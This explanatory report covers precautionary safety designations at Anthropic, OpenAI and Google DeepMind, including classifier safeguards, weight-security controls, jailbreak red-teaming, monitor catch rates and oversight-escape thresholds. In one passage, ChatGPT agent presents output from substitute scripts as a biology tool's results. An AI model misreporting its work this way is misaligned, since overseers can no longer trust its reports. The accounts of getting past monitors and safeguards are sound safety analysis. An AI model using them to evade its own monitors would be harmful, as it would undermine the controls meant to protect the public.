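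The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that monitor users' messages and Claude's answers and block harmful material as it appears. Anthropic sorted possible uses into prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly permissible, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The announcement describes the classifiers as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but according to a footnote in the longer report, they covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them.

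In Anthropic's routine tests with single harmful requests, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43 per cent of the time, slightly less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer, and the overall rate of harmless responses rose to 98.76 per cent. These requests were simple. Testers who tried harder, as a determined attacker would, found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified ways to fix them.

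Because Anthropic expected more jailbreaks, it also prepared to respond to them quickly. It searches past conversations with slower, more accurate monitoring systems, pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, and has contractors watch public forums and black markets. When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate many variations, then train a classifier on them to block similar attempts. It aimed to do this within days or weeks, depending on the severity.

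Safeguards like these inevitably block some legitimate science. Anthropic therefore set up access controls that exempt vetted organisations from certain classifiers. To qualify, an organisation needs an existing relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following its usage rules. Anthropic continues to monitor exempt users and can switch the classifiers back on.

For the security standard, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. Employees who need access to the model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires after a limited time. Company computers run only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code require additional reviews. The policy had anticipated that 5 to 10 per cent of staff would work on security, and the actual share was 5.2 per cent.

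The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Model weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make them slow to steal. In a hypothetical case, a thief copying one terabyte of weights at 10 gigabytes a day would need 100 days, which leaves a lot of time to notice the theft. Anthropic called its actual limits preliminary and expected it would take time to make them low enough to have this effect.

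Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's earlier models stayed under ASL-2, and new customers could choose Sonnet 4, which did not have the stricter classifiers. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about biological risk for ChatGPT agent.

### A question left open

Anthropic said that it would continue to test Opus 4. If it concluded that the model had not crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, it might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections and return to ASL-2. A finding that the model had crossed the threshold would have confirmed that the protections were required. Anthropic set no date for a conclusion, and warned that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold.

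Anthropic does not appear to have publicly confirmed or reversed the decision. Its public log of policy updates had no entry doing either as of 26 May 2026. Anthropic revised the system card in July and September 2025, and the listed changes are a new footnote, formatting and corrections to some coding results. By February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy had replaced the structure that the decision was based on.

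The lack of an answer is not very surprising, since the precautionary rule gave Anthropic little reason to find out whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Proof that it had would have required no new safeguards, and while proof that it hadn't would have allowed Anthropic to remove some, its next models were likely to need them anyway. AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic credited the policy with speeding up work on the ASL-3 safeguards, but said that telling when models cross a threshold was still difficult.

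### The insider exclusion

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The earlier text covered theft by the company's own employees and explicitly excepted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Here, "sophisticated" describes any employee who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore still covers employees without such access but excludes the people best placed to steal the weights, whatever their skill or motive. The policy does not define "systems that process model weights" or indicate how many employees can get access to them.

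The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt welcomed the new protections but criticised the change as "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025).

Anthropic called the change minor and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. Its main concern under CBRN-3 was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The ASL-3 security standard also applied to a threshold for automated AI research, where the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company. Such sabotage generally doesn't depend on stolen weights.

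The argument about numbers is not entirely convincing, because although a small group of potential thieves makes theft less likely, a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's ASL-3 report described stolen weights as a way to get around its monitoring and safeguards. The company still had some protection against the employees it excluded from the standard. The rule that a second person must approve access applies to them, and Anthropic promised to strengthen its defences against sophisticated insiders as it prepared for higher security levels.

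Anthropic published the change and its reasons, which weighs against the claim that it acted "quietly". Greenblatt's point about timing is harder to answer, because amending a standard days before first having to meet it raises the suspicion that the developer would otherwise have failed. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic would have met the original standard.

The new wording also later led to a dispute about the cloud companies whose data centres run Anthropic's models. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, argued that "insiders" naturally means people who work at Anthropic, so the exclusion could not cover staff at Amazon or Google. On that reading, Anthropic would have to be highly protected against theft by those companies' employees, which the post doubted. Anthropic's side replied that the May update had put the scenario out of scope, and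 that the standard still covered partner employees with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The disagreement suggests that the definition was too loose for outsiders to check whether Anthropic complied with it.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic committed in its first policy, in 2023, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Opus 4 was released, Obsolete reported that the current policy still had no public definition of ASL-4, even though Anthropic was treating the model as ASL-3 and claimed to have ruled out the need for ASL-4.

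An Anthropic spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated because the October 2024 revision had redefined the levels to describe sets of safeguards instead of models. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the original promise was more specific. Anthropic had also promised that before training an ASL-3 model it would have "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to ASL-4.

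Anthropic had openly, though not prominently, withdrawn its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. In the changelog for version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, it explained that dangerous capabilities do not come neatly grouped into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The summary on its website mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. Obsolete corrected its article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, described the change.

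The newsletter asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined process for changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. These safeguards are real, but they are internal, and the two officers who propose changes to the rules also make the determinations under those rules.

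Anthropic had defined the threshold, as it said, but version 2.2 did not yet describe the ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic promised only to add in a future update. If the follow-up assessment had found that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, Anthropic would have had no written standard to apply. For CBRN-3, Anthropic had published numerical cutoffs that outsiders could compare with the scores, including the awkward ones for Sonnet 4. Because CBRN-4 had no such warning tests, outsiders mostly had to trust the company's conclusion that the model was still far from that threshold.

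## OpenAI's precautionary High designation in biology for ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and draw on a user's files to complete a task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution eight weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

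In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the second version of its Preparedness Framework that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to release in the areas it tracked. When it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology that July, it relied on safeguards instead to make the product safe to release.

### From medium to High

Under the first version of the framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each risk area and could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. OpenAI gave o3-mini, a small reasoning model, a medium rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group gave the same rating in February 2025 to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports.

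That rating covered a wide range of ability. When it launched deep research, OpenAI already considered its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI (2025) repeated the warning in the April system card for its newer reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". The Safety Advisory Group still determined that both models were below High.

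OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini one day after publishing the second version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, which had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it now called flawed, and began assessing capability and safeguards separately. OpenAI also committed to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

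OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, said the company expected upcoming models to reach High. OpenAI had already applied early versions of the planned safeguards to o3, which it still placed below the threshold, and the board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach High. ChatGPT agent, from the same model family as o3, came out four weeks after OpenAI's June post.

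### Automated tests

OpenAI ran the same four automated biology tests on o3 and on the agent, using versions trained to answer even dangerous requests.

| Test | Human scores | o3, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of making a biological weapon | None published | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Average 40% | Above the human average | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models |
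| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | 43%, which OpenAI later revised down | Highest of the models tested, but below the median expert |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind learned by doing | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two | Between the two |

ChatGPT agent did not beat any human score that o3 had failed to beat. It scored highest of the models on the protocol questions, but OpenAI had since lowered o3's score after further work to remove contamination (cases where a model can look up an answer instead of working it out). In July, every model scored below the median expert on that test. OpenAI did not say what score on any of the four tests would have indicated High.

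The agent also did about as well as o3 on cybersecurity and AI research tasks, and OpenAI kept it below High in cybersecurity.

These tests may have understated the agent's new capabilities. OpenAI treats looked-up answers as contamination because it wants to measure reasoning, which makes sense for comparing models. But a missing step is just as useful to a would-be attacker if the model found it in an obscure paper as if the model worked it out, and the agent was best at finding information.

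### Hands-on tests by experts

OpenAI also had eight outside experts from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, test a version of the agent without refusals. They found it roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that involved finding and combining many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

The clearest result comes from ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The sample is tiny, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so another model only as capable as o3 might also have beaten it on them. However, SecureBio had picked 15 virology questions in a similar way, and the agent failed those just as o3 did. This suggests the gain on literature questions was real, though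 limited to that kind of work.

Other results were mixed. The agent almost always designed DNA fragments correctly in a standard exercise. It partly completed a simulated task about acquiring a pathogen, and avoided an error that had stopped earlier models. When it couldn't install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. The product seemed to change during two of the tests. The agent began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches, and scored below o3.

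Two virologists from SecureBio spent about ten hours questioning the agent. They found it better than earlier models at citing obscure publications and at handling several related requests at once, from background knowledge to experimental design.

Seven other biosafety and biosecurity experts used the agent for three to five hours each and rated its success at 7.7 out of 10 on average. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields the most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills, but they worried about a resourceful, persistent novice. The agent also made mistakes that could set even a fairly experienced person back by months.

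This evidence fits the definition of High only loosely, because the definition concerns novices and the experts saw the largest benefit for people with more training. The line between the two groups is unclear, since OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. OpenAI's threat model also included a second route to harm, in which the model helps experts create or modify known threats. That route was not part of the High threshold, but OpenAI also built safeguards against it before the launch.

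To test for the Critical level, experts from Signature Science, a national security company, assessed whether the agent could help design new biological threats. They rated none of the conversations as Critical. The agent summarised published research well but did not add significantly to existing resources.

### What tipped the decision

OpenAI's stated reason for the designation was that the agent was an incremental improvement on models already on the cusp of High, and that steps that look minor individually can together take a model over the threshold.

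If each new model scores 3 points more than the last on a test with a 4-point margin of error, no model is clearly better than its predecessor, but the total gain after four releases is 12 points. A developer that only compares each model with the previous one could therefore release a very dangerous model without noticing a dangerous increase at any step. OpenAI's definition of High avoids this problem in principle, because it compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Under that definition, the agent's similarity to o3 doesn't justify rating the agent below High, because it is just as much a reason to doubt that o3 was below High.

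The argument is sound, but OpenAI could also have applied it to deep research in February or o3 in April, since it considered its models close to the High threshold both times. It published no result on which o3 was clearly below the threshold and the agent was not.

The agent's tools explain part of the difference. o3 could already search the web and run code. The agent added a remote browser that it could operate by sight, a terminal and connections to services such as Google Drive, and it could work through longer tasks. SecureBio's results suggest that these additions helped, but the seven experts found the agent weaker on tasks that required action than on those that required only an answer, possibly because of technical glitches.

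It may also have mattered that OpenAI's safeguards were more ready by July, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason. If it had called o3 High in April, it would have had to show that its safeguards were sufficient or delay the release. By July it had used the early safeguards on o3 to improve its monitoring and, as OpenAI put it in June, to "work out the kinks" in human review, so a High designation required much less additional work. No public evidence shows that this influenced the decision, but it would help explain why similar scores led to different outcomes three months apart. Anthropic had openly prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them.

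The Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High and later found the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership had the final say. Under the framework, the group can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. Its recommendation had the same practical effect as finding that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not claim that it had.

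OpenAI announced no change in the status of its previously released models, and in one of the agent's test results it still labelled o4-mini "not a High capability model in biology". The distinction made less difference to o3 users than it seems, because o3 already had early versions of the same safeguards.

### What High switched on

OpenAI sorted biological information into three groups. The most dangerous is weapons-making help that has hardly any legitimate use. The second is detailed help with work such as modifying or growing biological agents, which a vaccine researcher might need but an attacker could misuse. The third is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse the first, never to give detailed, actionable help with the second, and to answer the third.

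Two automated monitors check every conversation with the agent, including the user's messages, the agent's use of tools and its final answers. A fast classifier flags content related to biology. A slower reasoning model then categorizes that content and determines whether the user may see it.

OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of misuse, has specialists review suspicious accounts and bans users who try to create a biological threat. In extreme cases it may inform the police. It expected a real attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months, which would give reviewers time to notice. To find weaknesses after launch, it invited selected researchers to submit universal jailbreaks for a reward. It also planned to offer vetted biodefence and life sciences institutions a less restricted version that would still block help with weapons.

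The High level also requires stronger security around the model. OpenAI's framework lists the required practices, including strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, and independent audits. The agent's system card describes OpenAI's security in a few general sentences and does not go through that list, so outsiders could not check whether the company met its own standard. Anthropic had published much more about its security controls in May.

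### How well the safeguards held up

In June, Heidecke had told Axios that "we basically need, like, near perfection" in blocking harmful uses. He said that blocking 99 per cent of them would not be enough, and neither would a failure rate of one in 100,000.

In the tests OpenAI published, ChatGPT agent's training alone produced safe responses to 87.9 per cent of difficult prompts from biologists trying to get forbidden answers, compared with 77.9 per cent for o4-mini. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content in a test set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. About a third of the content it flagged was acceptable.

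If the two layers failed independently, about 2 per cent of such attempts would get past both. This is a very rough estimate, because the figures come from different test sets and a trick that works on the model may also work on the monitor. Both sets were also much harder than ordinary use. Still, the gap between 2 per cent and "near perfection" shows how much OpenAI depended on catching people over time and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

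OpenAI asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack an early version of the whole system. They made 179 submissions, including 25 cases where the agent seemed too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided after review that the content was acceptable.

FAR.AI, an AI research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three ways past some of its defences, but none past all of them. It concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and its use of tools, which could become a single point of failure.

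The UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding seven universal attacks over four rounds that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given it information an ordinary attacker would not have, including the monitors' reasoning and the text of the content policy. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. Finding and fixing these attacks improved the safeguards, but it is weak evidence about how hard the next one would be to find.

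OpenAI tested its account enforcement by sending two days of the testers' conversations through its normal review process. Reviewers banned every tester who had been active. A real attacker could open another account after a ban. OpenAI described measures against this but reported no test of them.

OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It also acknowledged that forbidden information might appear briefly in the agent's visible working before the monitors blocked the final answer, but doubted that these fragments would be detailed enough to cause harm.

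### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also ran a study with novices. After a first round with experienced testers who had no biosafety background, it recruited contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents. They could use search engines but no language model for one quiz, and both search engines and ChatGPT agent for the other.

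| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First biological agent | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second biological agent | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. The results are good evidence against an effect of that size, but not against a smaller one. On the first quiz, the margins of error are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

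The quizzes also could not show whether the agent had High capability, because participants used the product with its safeguards on. A low score could mean that the model could offer little help or that the safeguards blocked its help. OpenAI therefore reported the study as a test of the safeguards. Anthropic had removed Claude's safeguards for its human trial, which made that trial much more useful for judging capability.

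The study was limited even as a test of safeguards, because an hour-long quiz is a poor test of whether users can gather dangerous information piece by piece over many sessions. OpenAI cited the study as evidence that they could not, though its own threat model involves weeks or months of effort.

### GPT-5 and the new default

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after launching the agent. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company treated the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High in biology and chemistry "similarly to ChatGPT agent". OpenAI again said it had no definitive evidence and was taking a precautionary approach.

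When OpenAI repeated the designation for gpt-5-thinking, it extended the precaution to much more ordinary use. ChatGPT agent was a specialised product with unusual tools, while OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking, its main reasoning model, as the direct successor to o3.

Such a precaution becomes a default because a developer that has treated one model as High for being close to the threshold needs a good reason to treat a more capable successor as anything less. The safeguards already exist, and keeping them has little downside beyond the legitimate questions they block. OpenAI still described the practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. In the agent's system card, OpenAI had set no date for a final finding and named no result that would lead it to withdraw the designation.

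### Why High is hard to confirm

The most direct way to confirm that a model has High capability would be to give it to novices without safeguards and test whether they can do the laboratory work. They would have to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. In June 2025, OpenAI said it was investing in such studies. It also acknowledged that its capability assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons.

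Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this type in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted tasks in a physical laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

This result gives no sign that AI helped, and it counts against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. But the percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a standard statistical calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect an improvement only if AI raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 per cent. Detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as this trial had. A doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried, so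 the trial does not establish whether such models were High.

The models also change faster than researchers can test them. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, GPT-5 had been available for six months.

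## Google DeepMind's alert-threshold reports for Gemini, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL), its term for a capability threshold, because a developer is often well into building its next model by the time it finishes testing the current one. Crossing an alert threshold means that a Gemini model may reach the CCL before the next round of tests, not that the current model has already reached it. Google should then examine the current model more closely and get safeguards ready.

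Google has reported alerts in two areas. The cyber alert began with Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 and was still in force for Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. The alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons began with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025 and had lapsed by November. Google concluded that none of these models had reached a critical capability level (CCL), but it was less definite about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

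### What an alert does

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that if a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the CCL. This assumption holds only if capabilities improve fairly smoothly, so Google also planned to test after any exceptional jump.

After an alert, Google can therefore no longer claim that its next few models will stay below the CCL. It can still claim that the current model is below the CCL, but it has to check that claim more carefully.

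Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company, after an alert, to assess how close the model is to the CCL, with outside experts "as needed", and to draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on applying safeguards. The framework sets no deadline for these steps and does not require Google to hold back the model in the meantime.

If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept it before a general release. The framework also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights. In judging whether the risk is acceptable, Google may consider other companies' models. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public, Google can argue that releasing its own adds little risk.

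The internal Responsibility and Safety Council made release decisions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

### How often Google tests

In the first version of the framework, published in May 2024, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. With tests a factor of 6 apart, the alert threshold must be at least 6x below the CCL, and a gap of exactly 6x leaves almost no margin for weak elicitation or slow testing. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was also 6x, but Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, which left a small margin.

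Version 2.0, from February 2025, replaced both numbers with regular testing and extra tests after unusual jumps. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, Google would run the tests for the first release of a new frontier model, and again for a later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Under version 3.1 of the framework, dated 17 April 2026, a later version of a model needs the full assessment only if Google also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. This saves Google a lot of work on minor updates, but Google must judge whether an improvement is dangerous before running the tests designed to show that. It may use lighter versions of the tests to help decide. The framework sets no date for retesting an unchanged model, although Google may update its risk assessments after incidents or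 other evidence from use.

Without a fixed interval, outsiders can no longer work out how large the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL needs to be. Google described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but as "marginally earlier" in the glossary of version 3.1. Google does not list the new wording among its changes and may not have moved any threshold. But if the gap is now marginal, an alert gives much less warning than it used to.

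The table lists the alerts Google has reported, the CBRN result for Gemini 3 Pro, and the less definite findings for Argon.

| Model | Domain | Alert threshold | CCL | Google's stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Test more often, speed up safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Confirm that the CCL was not met |
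| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | CBRN | Reached | At first not ruled out, later not reached | Further analysis |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Continue to deploy safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | CBRN | Not reached, under new rules | Not reached | Keep safeguards as a precaution |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Keep safeguards active |
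| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Cyber and biology | Implied | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching it | New safeguards |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the first cyber alert

Google tested the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, on two sets of hacking challenges. The first set measured autonomous attacks, and the model solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google developed the second set with an outside partner and based it on skills that real attackers need, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden. The model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges in that set, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

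These results reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the CCL for help with high-impact cyberattacks. Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL, but announced a response plan of more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Because Google keeps its alert thresholds internal, outsiders cannot tell whether the model had only just crossed this one.

Google followed part of the plan in May, when it released an updated version. It relied on the earlier results in the areas without an alert but repeated some of the cyber tests. Compared with the March version, the update solved one fewer easy challenge, two more medium ones and the same number of hard ones. Google again found it below the CCL.

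Google's experts thought the model could lower barriers at several stages of making a CBRN weapon, but that it did not consistently help with the hardest steps. A patient user could also get much of the same information from Gemini 2.0. Google reported no CBRN alert until the summer.

### Deep Think and the alert that lapsed

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, covers a model that spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. The model reached the CBRN alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the critical capability level (CCL). According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, later analysis confirmed that it had not.

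Google had therefore settled the question within about four months, but its summary gives only the outcome of the analysis, not the evidence that changed its assessment. Anthropic had responded to similar doubts about Claude Opus 4 with a precautionary designation and never publicly resolved them.

One possible source is a laboratory trial that Panoplia Laboratories was running with money from the Frontier Model Forum. It compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. This matches the design of the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no statistically significant difference in how many novices completed the core sequence of tasks, although the AI group had somewhat higher success rates on most individual tasks. Google considered the Panoplia trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, but did not say whether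 they also influenced the decision about Deep Think.

Google also rewrote the CCL in September 2025, between the two findings. The old CCL applied to models that could make an attacker with few resources significantly more able to cause a mass casualty event. The new one applies to models that could give attackers with low to medium resources enough help in certain "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It also covers better-equipped attackers, but expected harm depends on how likely people are to attempt and complete an attack as well as on what the model can do.

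Under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, but it does not seem to have been less capable than Deep Think. It did better on LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory biology, and about the same on a test of virology troubleshooting. The alert most likely lapsed because Google had changed how it measured danger. Google more or less acknowledged this when it described the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

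The new calibration may well be better. When Google's experts tried to get weapons help from Gemini 3 Pro, it mostly saved them time by summarising public information. In chemistry, biology and radiology, its answers lacked the detail and correct sequence of steps that an attacker would need. Outside testers found that it could save trained users time in chemistry and biology, but that it had little value for less trained people and sometimes made things worse. Another group of testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second of four grades, and judged its answers too incomplete to give significant help.

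Google changed the threshold's definition and ended the alert at the same time, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the new threshold is more accurate or just more lenient. Ending the alert made little practical difference, because Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place.

### Gemini 3 Pro outgrows the cyber test

On the second set of hacking challenges, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. In two cases the model found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts thought it could probably have solved those challenges properly, so they included both in the count.

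With only one hard challenge left, the existing test could measure little further progress. Google had expected this and built 13 harder challenges with the same partner, each simulating a complete attack. The model might have to explore a network, exploit a weakness, map what lies behind it and then break into a second system. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Based on these preliminary results, Google concluded that the model was past the alert threshold but below the CCL.

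The result is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about the CCL, which concerns how much the model helps a human attacker. An attacker can connect the stages and use the model for the difficult individual steps, which Gemini 3 Pro was good at. In a hypothetical attack with five stages costing $100,000 each, a model that halved the cost of four stages would save the attacker $200,000, or 40 per cent, even if it scored zero on a test of complete attacks.

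Google's own threat model reflects this. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. An estimate of how much Gemini 3 Pro would reduce those costs would have answered the question much more directly than the 13 complete attacks did.

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people several hours, Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 but stayed substantially below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) had introduced a CCL for harmful manipulation with version 3.0. To test for it, Google measured how much conversations with the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in a study of 610 volunteers. The model was more persuasive than written flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were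 not close to the alert threshold.

### What would end an alert

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the Critical Capability Level (CCL), according to the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents. It was the fourth model to reach the alert threshold, counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google meant the alert to flag a CCL that a model might reach before the next tests, but three later models had not reached it. The first alert may still have been justified, since scores rose a lot in the meantime. New models are rarely worse at hacking than old ones, so once one model crosses the alert threshold, its successors almost certainly will too. Outsiders therefore learn very little from repeated alerts. The alert can end only if a model reaches the CCL, or if Google changes the threshold or the way it measures risk.

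A model that completed several of the 13 simulated attacks would be clear evidence that it had reached the CCL. A trial in which people with the model attacked test networks far more cheaply than people without it would be stronger evidence, because it would measure uplift directly. An investigation showing that a model had done the hard parts of a real attack would also be stronger evidence. Google explained in the Gemini 3 Pro report that if it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

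To support the opposite conclusion, Google would need to show that even a model that solves nearly all the individual steps barely lowers the cost of a serious attack, perhaps because defenders use the same models to fix weaknesses first. Version 3.1 allows Google to update an alert threshold if the risk remains acceptable and the model's capabilities "remain distant from a CCL". Google can also adjust the threshold if rapid progress has made the buffer too small.

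The option to update the threshold is reasonable, because a threshold that every new model crosses is not much use as a warning. The risk is that Google raises it each time a model crosses it, until there is hardly any gap between the threshold and the CCL. The only safeguard is the condition that the model must be distant from the CCL, and Google itself judges whether it is.

### Tracked Capability Levels

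In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". Google set one for CBRN weapons and one for models that might escape human oversight.

The CBRN level applies when a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of an attack that causes significant but not severe harm. A model can therefore reach this level while below the CCL. Google must then assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and its governance body must find that risk acceptable before a general release. Google does not have to write a safety case.

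Alerts work as before, because Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. In the CBRN area, though, Google must now get a model's safeguards approved at a lower level of danger, whereas an alert only requires it to investigate and make a plan. Cyber has no TCL, so adding TCLs does not affect the area where Google's models have been in alert the longest.

The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its own situation. Google took the definition almost word for word from an exploratory CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Gemini 3 Pro had been below that level, solving 1 of 4 stealth challenges and 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

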